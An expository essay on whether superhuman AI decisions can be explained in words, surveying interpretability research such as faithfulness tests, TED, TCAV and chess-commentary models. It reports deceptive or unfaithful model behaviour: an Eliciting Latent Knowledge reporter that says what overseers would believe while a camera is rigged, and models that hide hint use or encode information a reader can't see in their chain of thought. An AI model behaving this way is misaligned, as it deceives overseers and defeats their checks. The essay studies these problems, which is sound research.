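# Explaining superhuman machine decisions in natural language: when human explanations may not exist

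## What does it take to explain a machine's decision in words?

Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the branch of computer science that tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand. The hardest systems to explain are superhuman ones, which do a given task measurably better than the best people, even if they are weak at everything else. Chess programs have been superhuman since the late 1990s and Go programs since about 2016. People affected by such a system's decisions often want the reasons in ordinary words, but it is not obvious that anyone can provide them.

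Suppose a computer controls the cooling plant of a large building, much as companies already do with data centres. The controller reads several hundred sensors that measure temperatures, pressures, flow rates and the weather outside, and every few minutes it changes a dozen settings on pumps, fans and valves. Over a year the building uses less electricity than it did under its best human operators, and no room overheats. One warm evening the controller switches off a chiller, a machine that cools water, when every operator would have left it running. The power bill falls again, and an engineer wants to know why the controller switched the chiller off.

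### What is inside the controller

The controller is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic. It takes in sensor readings and outputs settings. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values (the weights), adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. The list of numbers at one layer for a particular input is that layer's activation. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. A procedure measures how far the network's output falls short of a target, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the shortfall, and repeats this many times.

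The training procedure is well understood, and students often program it in a first machine-learning course, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. The opacity belongs to the finished network, whose relevant parts nobody can survey. Pushmeet Kohli, then a research leader at the AI company DeepMind, attributed this to a change in how programs are made (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). Programmers used to specify how a program should behave, but now they specify what it should achieve, and training finds a way to achieve it. The engineers of the cooling plant asked for low electricity use and safe temperatures. They never wrote a rule for when to switch off a chiller, so they cannot look one up in a design document.

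A machine may learn concepts during training. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps to solve a task and includes nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can use the concept to identify birds and can teach it to someone else. The definition doesn't require a concept to have a name.

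### Reasons, good reasons and checks

Suppose someone tells the engineer that the outdoor air was about to cool, so the remaining chillers could carry the load. That may well be true, and if so, switching off the chiller was sensible. But this is a justification, a reason to think the decision was good. The network's output may have depended on something else, such as a fluctuation in one pressure sensor that came before quiet evenings in the training data. Philosophers make the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates reasons that favour an action from reasons that move the agent to act. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, but introduce it because several ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives.

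An explanation must give the system's actual reason for a decision, in a form that a person can understand and use to predict what the system would do in similar cases. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, list the questions an explanation should help to answer. In the cooling plant, these would be which readings mattered most, whether the chiller would have stayed on if one reading had been different, and why it did stay on the evening before, when conditions looked the same. Answering them does not require tracing every multiplication, just as people can explain their decisions without knowing what their neurons did.

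Verification means checking that a decision is correct or safe without needing to know what led to it. For example, the engineer can read the electricity meter and set a hard limit on room temperature. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat this kind of evidence as an alternative to explanation. People may trust an automatic landing system because it has fewer incidents than human pilots, and an encryption system because of a mathematical proof. Computers can now check even enormous proofs line by line. But Kohli said in the same interview that people can verify only what they can specify, so if the engineer forgets to specify humidity, the system can pass every check even when the building is full of mould.

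### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be wrong about the system it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. If a second program is trained on explanations that human operators wrote, and it adds a sentence beside each of the controller's decisions, the sentences will sound like an experienced operator, but nothing ensures that they reflect the controller's arithmetic.

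An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional tool that highlights the words that supposedly drove a language system's answer. The tool actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the explanations that look better and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight is false. People also can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

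Prediction offers a better test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, let an observer (another AI model) see one of a language model's answers and then guess its answer to a slightly altered question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, their score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

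the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who goes from 70% to 79% scores 0.3. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions about such matters as heart disease and income, the models' explanations of themselves scored between 0.11 and 0.37. So they carried real information. But between 5% and 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong guess. GPT-5.2, given a choice between letting four men die and swerving into four women, stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it swerved into the men.

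These tasks used a few everyday features, such as a patient's age or an employee's salary. A good score on them is encouraging for explaining ordinary decisions, but it is weak evidence that we can explain a network that reads several hundred sensors and outperforms every human.

### What the explanation is for

How faithful an explanation must be depends on what the engineer wants to do with it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists uses that people have for explanations: improving their own understanding, checking someone else's, teaching, assigning blame, and persuading. An operator who only wants to learn to run the plant better can do so from a good justification, even if it played no part in the controller's decision. Catching errors requires more faithfulness. If the controller reacted to a flutter in one pressure sensor, replacing that sensor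 could ruin the controller's performance, and an explanation that cited the evening air would hide that danger.

EU law also requires explanations to describe how a decision was actually made. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a judgment about an Austrian who could not get a mobile phone contract of €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit too low. The court held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand and challenge the decision. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may be suitable, but handing over the algorithm is not, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and understandable to a layperson, which is difficult to achieve for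 a large network.

Assigning responsibility also calls for explanations. Statistics can show that a system is safer than people overall, but as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, they cannot settle who was to blame for a particular decision. Explanations take time, however. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients.

### Two overlapping sets

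Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, gave a talk at ICLR in 2022, *Beyond interpretability*, whose goal was a language that would let people learn from AI. Schut and colleagues reproduce the picture behind this programme, which is two overlapping circles. One circle, H, contains what people represent, and the other, M, contains what the machine represents. In the cooling plant, outdoor temperature belongs in the overlap. The annoyance of neighbours who can hear the fans belongs only to H, since no sensor records it. M may also have a part outside H, written M − H, perhaps containing a pattern across forty sensors that predicts a drop in demand and that no operator has noticed.

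Most explanation methods work in the overlap. For example, Kim told Quanta Magazine (2019) that doctors who diagnose cancer care about a patient's age and past chemotherapy, so a model becomes more understandable if researchers can show that it uses these factors too. Doctors also have words, such as sepsis and hypertension, for combinations of measurements. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, engineers can train a system to connect its inputs to such terms if they know the terms in advance and have plenty of labelled data. This is useful, but the resulting explanations can only use concepts that people already have words for. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap, with limited success.

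The overlapping circles somewhat overstate how much human and machine concepts have in common. Researchers once found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the concept it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways, and they expect the same of most supposedly shared concepts. It is safer to treat the concepts in the overlap as close enough for the purpose. Experiments are needed to show whether the machine-only part contains anything useful, and the best-known evidence that it does comes from the chess program AlphaZero.

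### Three reasons an explanation may be missing

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, collect explanations from people who work in a field and add them to the training data, so that the system learns to produce an explanation along with each prediction. They tried this on skin cancer and on the smell of chemicals. But no operator would have switched off the chiller, so no logbook contains a reason for doing it that the system could learn from.

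A machine's decision may rest on a concept that human language has no word for. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, which has no single-word equivalent in English. Their machine example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suggest that the move was based on some general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and do not yet understand.

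The decision to switch off the chiller has no short explanation because it has too many parts, even though each part has a name. It was the sum of perhaps three thousand small effects, each involving a familiar reading at a known time, and no ten of them account for much of it. The engineer could print the full list, but it would be too long for her to follow.

Any of these can occur without the others. The controller may have found a rule that nobody had thought of, such as "switch off the third chiller when cloud follows a hot noon". There is then no human explanation to copy, but the rule fits in one plain sentence. A network may detect a disease that doctors also detect and have described in thousands of reports, but do it by a texture in the image for which they have no term. Copying the doctors' explanations would then give the wrong reason. A bank's network may weigh five hundred ordinary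 facts about an applicant, so that no summary of its decision is both brief and accurate, even though loan officers have always made and explained such decisions.

Hewitt and colleagues concede to their critics that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though at cumbersome length. If so, lacking a word for a concept means lacking a short explanation of it, until somebody coins the word. The physicist Steven Weinberg remarked that a full record of every molecule in a glass of water would be "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise the temperature. Once people have the concept of temperature, a single number describes the water well enough for many purposes.

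### Not available now, or not possible

A decision that nobody can explain may still have an explanation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) helps separate these claims by defining two kinds of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that matter. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The weaker kind is relative to a person and a time, so an engineer's failure to understand a decision today is no evidence about whether she, or a better-equipped colleague, will understand it next year. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies this analysis to machine learning.

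The stronger sense depends on what "impossible" means. *Grounds for trust* (2019) considers logical, metaphysical and practical readings. There seems to be no logical contradiction in a person surveying every element of a computation. A metaphysical reading needs an account of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. That leaves practical impossibility, which is how Humphreys himself describes simulations. He says their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

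That is surely right about large networks, but it concerns knowing *all* the relevant elements, which an explanation doesn't require. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that any explanation approximates the process behind a decision and so loses information. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want faithfulness judged by degree instead. The claim worth arguing about is therefore the narrower one that no account short enough for a person to follow would let that person predict the system well enough for the purpose at hand. A record of failed attempts cannot establish this, because the argument has to cover every possible account, including those in words that nobody has coined yet.

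The three reasons fare differently against that standard. The lack of examples to copy reflects only the training data available now. A missing word is a permanent obstacle only if people could not learn the concept even with help. Only the lack of a short account seems provable, and only for a stated length and accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues reject the hope that larger models will close the gap by themselves, because they forecast that superhuman machines will likely widen it. They offer this forecast as a reason for people to expand what they know.

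### A translator or a shared language

Kohli described the same gap when discussing how to give a machine instructions. In the 2019 interview, Wiblin asked him how people would communicate with a very powerful general system. Kohli answered that human language and human intelligence fit each other, but a different intelligence "might have its own language, might have its own concepts". People would then have to either build a translator between the two languages or make sure that the system works with human abstractions from the start. An engineer who wants the system to give reasons for its decisions faces much the same difficulty.

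Both proposals have drawbacks. A translator has nothing to translate into when people have no word for a concept the system uses. Restricting the system to human abstractions may reduce the performance that made it worth having. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that requiring explanations can make a system reject a solution because people cannot reduce it to factors they understand.

Another option is to expand the set of concepts that people understand. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model teach people through a long conversation, keeping track of what the learner has and has not understood. They imagine a chess model that introduces a new concept through puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The proposal relies on a cooperative model, and they accept that it is poorly suited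 to high-stakes safety work because a deceptive model could leave out the most important information.

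## Can a machine learn to explain by copying people?

The easiest way to build a translator like the one Kohli described is to teach it with examples. Engineers can record people explaining their own decisions, pair each explanation with the situation it describes, and train a network to produce explanations for new situations. Researchers were doing this for a computer game by 2017, and the explanations that language models write today are based largely on the same idea.

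### Thinking aloud for a frog

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog has to cross the screen from bottom to top, past cars and over floating logs. A program can learn to play well by trial and error, but it learns a table or network of numbers that means little to a player. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) tried to explain the program's moves in the words a person would have used in its place.

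The researchers asked 12 people on three continents to play while saying their thoughts aloud. A transcription service turned the speech into text, and the players matched their own remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. Because unscripted speech is hard to mark right or wrong, the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences and sets which kind of sentence fits each situation. Each training example contained the position before a move, the move, the position after it, and a sentence from the grammar.

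They trained a type of network used to translate between human languages. Its encoder compresses the positions and the move, written as a string of symbols, into a list of numbers. Its decoder turns that list into a sentence, word by word. On examples held back from training, the network produced the right kind of sentence between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right about 17% to 20% of the time.

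In a second experiment, 53 adults watched videos of three robots that moved identically as they fetched food across a field of obstacles. One robot gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. More viewers ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction than either of the others, and one viewer felt able to "get into" its mind.

But the translation network received only the board and the move, not the numbers that the game-playing program used to choose. Two programs that made the same move for different reasons would have got the same sentence. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that a rationalization need not represent the real decision process, and pointed out that people also make up plausible reasons when pressed. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), varied how much information the network received in order to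 produce different styles of explanation, so the account of a move could change while the decision stayed the same.

### A reason for every label

*TED* (Teaching Explanations for Decisions; Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) models its method on how a supervisor trains a new loan officer. The supervisor goes through old applications and gives the decision on each, along with a reason such as "insufficient salary". TED likewise adds an explanation E to each training example, which ordinarily has only a case X and a decision Y.

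Their simplest version joins the decision (Y) and the explanation (E) into a single label. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to four patients, two of them for reason 1 and two for reason 2. The system learns to choose between "A for reason 1" and "A for reason 2" as if these were different treatments, then splits its answer into a treatment and a reason. Any standard method for sorting cases into categories can learn to make this choice.

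Data sets with explanations were scarce, so the researchers made two. They labelled 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions using four rules: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise threaten, otherwise take an empty square. On unseen positions, the network gave the correct move and reason 96.3% of the time. It also chose the preferred move slightly more often than a network trained without reasons (97.4% against 96.5%). The researchers then used two short rules to generate reasons for about 10,000 home-loan applications. These rules predicted real repayment with only 72% accuracy, so the researchers changed the labels that disagreed with the rules. The trained system gave the expected reason 99.4% of the time, which they admit may be artificially high.

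No person explained anything in either experiment. Codella and colleagues then turned to skin cancer and chemical smells, and found that adding explanations to the training data sometimes made the predictions more accurate. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) added a way to train when some cases have no explanation. This is useful because the person who labelled a case years ago may have left or forgotten their reasons.

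One advantage of TED over the Frogger method is that the predicted reason can help produce the decision. In the loan experiment, each reason belonged to only one decision, so the researchers could read the decision off the predicted reason. However, TED can only choose from the reasons in its training data. Hind and colleagues count this as a strength because an auditor can read the complete list of reasons for which a bank will refuse a loan, but it is a serious limit for a superhuman system.

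### What the training rewards

Both methods reward the same thing. Let s be the situation, a the action and e the explanation that a person gave. Training adjusts the weights to make

p(e | s, a),

the probability of the human explanation given the situation and the action, as high as possible across the examples. The process by which the machine chose a appears nowhere in this expression. If the machine and the person happen to decide in similar ways, the words may describe both, but the training doesn't check.

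The cooling plant's logbooks contain no case like the controller's decision to switch off the chiller, but a network trained on them will still produce an explanation for it. It will probably reuse one from the most similar case in the logbooks, such as an evening when operators switched off a chiller because the building was empty. The explanation will sound normal, and the engineer will have no way to tell that it came from a different situation.

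She could ask the best operators to study the decision afterwards and write down the reason for it. Their answer might be an excellent justification, and she could test it in a simulation. But it would be a guess about why the controller made the decision, because the operators know no more than she does about which readings it used. If she trains a network on a thousand such guesses, the network will learn to make the kind of guesses that experts make.

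### Reporting what the system knows

One might hope to do better by giving the explaining network access to the machine's internal state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, argued that access may not be enough. (The center is a research group that works on how to keep powerful AI systems under control.)

In their example, an AI system operates the locks and devices of a vault that guards a diamond. The system contains a predictor, a network that takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond after rigging the camera to show it still in place. To predict that video correctly, the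 predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and in this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an additional network component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". Training it requires correct answers, which people can supply only for plans they understand. The hope is that a reporter that answers honestly about those plans will also do so about plans that nobody understands.

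Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get a perfect score in training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. They disagree when the camera shows a convincing fake picture, which is when the owner needs the truth. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, the human simulator will score better because it reproduces them.

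This is a harder form of the Frogger problem. The vault's reporter has access to everything inside the predictor, but it may still learn to give only the answers a person would have given. In the cases that matter, there is no human answer to copy, even though everyone knows what "the diamond is gone" means.

The researchers tried to rescue the reporter by a kind of game, in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for any conceivable case that defeats it. Some proposals improve the data:

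- A person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then supply the true answers. This defeats a reporter that copies the second person. It doesn't defeat one that reasons as well as possible using human ideas, which would check for every trick a person might think of and still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.
- AI assistants could help people learn more until they understand the harder plans. But training a network may be a much cheaper way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science. A program that predicts how proteins fold may cost far less to train than one that can also explain why.
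- People could adopt the machine's own model of the world, if a search could find a version they can use. The best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they could not use it to answer the question.

Other proposals penalise the human simulator for how it works. It has to contain a whole model of human thinking, so a penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator. This reasoning holds only if the predictor is fairly simple, because translating from a very large and unfamiliar model could be more complicated than imitating a person. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection. A penalty on answers that contradict each other across many videos looked more promising, but a reporter might learn to give false answers that are consistent. The Alignment Research Center later held a prize competition, and its *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to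 reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers that fit the video.

These objections show that a method *could* fail, but not how often it would, and the researchers say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. In 2021 one of them, Paul Christiano, put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The research group EleutherAI later took up the problem, and its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still describes the problem as unsolved, saying that nobody has a surefire way to find out what a trained model believes and that the usual approach is some version of asking it.

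### Reasoning in writing

Most people now also get explanations from AI by asking for them. A language model first learns from a huge amount of human-written text, including worked solutions and arguments. Developers then train many models further by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. These models therefore learn their style of explanation from people, then adapt it to a reward that usually depends only on the answer.

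Unlike a Frogger sentence, a chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can draw on it while answering, so the words may help produce the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses this to define faithfulness. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, the reasoning is faithful when P influences A through C (P → C → A). If P instead influences A directly, the chain of thought may agree with the answer and read well without having helped produce it.

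Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting hints. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the user's own opinion, and look for cases where it changes the model's answer. A faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

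These rates depend on what counts as admitting a hint. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who reads only the answer misses most of the admissions. Rewarding right answers can make models' reasoning less open about hints. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, and their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

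Another test removes one step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text and solving school mathematics problems. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. The low figures may exaggerate the problem, because removing a step that matters may not change the answer if a later step repeats it.

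Task difficulty also seems to affect how faithful a model's written reasoning is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they carry through, and links the causal role of the chain of thought to how hard the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. This is the most hopeful evidence for explanation by language models, because a model that can solve a hard problem only by writing out its reasoning has to put at least some of its working in the text. It offers little help with a chess network or a cooling controller, since neither works in writing.

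Even reasoning that determines a model's answer has to stay readable, and rewarding right answers does not keep it readable. Readable reasoning can also mislead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* distinguishes the steps that look important to a reader from the steps that affect the output, and describes evidence that models often keep generating text long after their answer is fixed. Young also cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that a model can encode information in its chain of thought where a human reader won't find it.

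### Explaining the moves of chess engines

Chess allows a stricter test, because a computer can check many of the claims in an explanation. Chess also has plenty of human commentary to copy. One recent collection contains 1,900 games narrated by the YouTube commentator Agadmator, with his words matched to the moves.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to explain chess moves to a club-level player. They used 325 pairs of a position and a move, split each commentary into small claims, and had GPT-5.4, itself one of the six, check the claims with a chess engine and other tools. One commentary, for example, falsely claimed that a queen attacked a bishop on b4. For 125 of the pairs, they also counted how many of the ideas in expert commentary the model had mentioned. Four of the models did the task both with and without chess tools of their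 own.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | not tested | 16.0% | not tested |
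| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | not tested | 13.9% | not tested |

Gemini's coverage fell when it had tools because it ran out of tool calls and wrote nothing for 25 positions. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, since human players found mistakes in many claims the checker had passed.

Tools clearly help with facts. They also raised GPT-5.4's score for recognising bad moves from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. Without them, it could barely tell a blunder from a sound move, and a commentator with that weakness can give reasons for either. Yet GPT-5.4 covered no more of the experts' ideas with the engine's help. An automatic grader misses much of this because the commentary is fluent. An earlier grading method, which asks a language model for an overall mark, gave high marks for relevance to a third of the commentaries in which at least half the checked claims were false.

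Training a model specifically for chess doesn't solve the problem. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) found that training on commentary greatly reduced a model's mistakes about what was on the board, but adding one extra training task led to longer lines of play and more illegal moves.

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a language model on invented reasoning. They gave another model, Gemini 3 Flash, a chess engine's solution to a puzzle and told it to write as though it were discovering the solution itself, without revealing that it had been given the answer. They trained a much smaller model, C1, on about 39,000 of these accounts and then rewarded it for finding the right move. C1 solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.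 The accounts were therefore useful for learning to play, but they describe how a person might have found the move, whereas the engine found it by searching through continuations. On the hardest puzzles, C1's accuracy fell from 26% to 22% during the reward stage, though this is weak evidence because there were only 100 such puzzles. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning for these puzzles doesn't capture the real logic.

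A chess engine usually passes its advice to a language model as text that lists a few candidate moves with a probability and a value for each. To measure what this text leaves out, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, trained two versions of the same language model. One received only the text, and the other also received the engine's activation, converted into 32 units that the language model could read alongside words. Commentary from the version with the activation scored 0.75 on an automatic scale, against 0.40 for the text-only version. Skilled players preferred the commentary from the version with the activation in 72% of 180 comparisons, and their ratings favored it more on insight than on accuracy.

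Harini and colleagues call the gap "verbalization debt" and conclude that an engine's internal state cannot pass faithfully into text. Their experiment shows only that a short list of moves and numbers loses information that helps with commentary. A longer or better description might lose less. The better commentary also doesn't show that the model reports the engine's reasons. Training still rewarded commentary that scored well against human examples, so the model could use the engine's state to write more perceptive commentary, much as the vault's reporter could read the predictor and still say what a person would.

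*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, the strongest player among these explaining models. QUEEN connects a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead. The researchers first taught QUEEN to answer questions about the board, then showed it explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. Seven rounds of further training followed. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions that followed from three candidate moves, another model merged these explanations into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. Its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster on the same online scale.

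The explanations improved less than the play. GPT-5.6-Sol, as judge, gave QUEEN 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, below the 3.61 it gave its own explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to false descriptions that pass from one round of training to the next. They also found that QUEEN reached a similar playing strength after three rounds when it started from sentences filled in from a hand-written scoring formula instead of another model's prose. Strong play is therefore poor evidence that QUEEN's explanations are correct.

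QUEEN might just copy Leela's move and make up a reason for it. This seems unlikely, because in a test of 1,000 positions with at least five reasonable moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538. But the test doesn't show whether the explanations influenced QUEEN's choices. The result also means that QUEEN's explanations are, at best, about its own choices rather than Leela's. Someone who wants to know why Leela chose its move has to start from Leela's own activations, either by attaching human words to parts of the network (semantic labelling) or by training a language model to describe the activations, as natural language autoencoders do.

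## How do researchers attach human words to what a network computes?

Semantic labelling starts with the network rather than with human commentary. A researcher picks out part of an activation, finds which inputs make it large, and names it. The name refers to something the network computed, unlike the Frogger sentences, which came from players who knew nothing about the program's numbers. But the names still come from people, or from a language model trained on human writing. The four best-known methods introduce human concepts at different steps, which largely determines what each one misses.

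### A fixed list of labelled pictures

Each unit in an image network produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds to each region of a picture. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched these units with words. They combined five collections of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, and added eleven colour names. They then tested every unit against 1,197 labels from the combined list.

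For each unit, they set a cut-off that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of the locations in the data set. The unit "fires" wherever its response is above the cut-off. The score for a unit and a label is

(area where the unit fires and the label applies) / (area where either is true).

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this score exceeds 0.04. If several labels pass, the unit gets the one with the highest score.

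Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 800, and they share 200. Together they cover 1,000 + 800 − 200 = 1,600 pixels, so the score is 200 / 1,600 = 0.125. That is three times the threshold, so the unit is labeled a dog detector unless another label scores higher. Yet 80% of the pixels it fires on lie outside dogs, and it misses three quarters of the dog pixels. With areas of this size, 70 shared pixels would have been enough to pass the threshold.

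A low threshold makes some sense, because a unit's grid is much coarser than a hand-drawn outline. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and moving the threshold changed how many units counted as detectors but not how the networks ranked. A low threshold is a weaker basis for telling someone what one particular unit does. Bau and colleagues also showed raters the regions that most activated each unit of one network, using only units that people had already managed to describe. The raters accepted the automatic label for 37% of units in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% for descriptions written by other people. One unit that a person had described as responding to horizontal lines got the automatic label "crosswalk".

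This method uses a list of human concepts chosen before anyone has looked at the network. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can match a concept people understand and still score badly because the concept isn't on the list. For example, the colour and texture words could describe only a minority of first-layer units. The list also can't include concepts that people have never named.

They also showed that the result depends on how a researcher divides up the activation. They replaced each of the 256 units in a layer with a random blend of all of them, using a rotation that loses no information. A network adjusted to undo the rotation would make exactly the same decisions, but the blends detected 80% fewer different concepts than the original units. Training had evidently lined up some nameable concepts with individual units, and a researcher who looked only at the blends would have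 missed most of them.

### A direction that someone decides to look for

A network may represent a concept by a pattern across many units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to look for such patterns, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough for some of the experiments. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept's vector, v, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

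The next step connects the concept to the network's decision. For each zebra picture x, the researcher calculates whether a tiny push along v would raise the network's output for "zebra". If h is that output and f(x) the activation, the effect of the push is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

the rate at which the output changes in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero. If the push would raise the output in 90 of 100 pictures, the score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so a concept that barely affects the output in every picture scores 1, while one that strongly raises it in half the pictures and lowers it in the rest scores 0.5.

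A random set of pictures also produces a direction with a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. A direction that passes may still reflect more than the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by how closely they matched a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs.

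The engineer in the cooling plant could use TCAV to look for evidence that her justification for switching off the chiller, that the air outside was about to cool, was also the controller's reason. She could collect sensor readings from evenings when the air was about to cool, find the matching direction in the controller's activations, and test whether a push along it favours switching off the chiller. But she has to think of the idea first. If the controller used a pattern across forty sensors that no operator has noticed, nobody will collect examples of it.

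### Building a network around human concepts

Both methods can also fail because the network never learned the concept in a form that they can find. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by forcing the network to use human concepts from the start. The first stage takes an input x and estimates a list of named concepts c, and the second stage sees only that list when it predicts the answer y:

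x → c → y.

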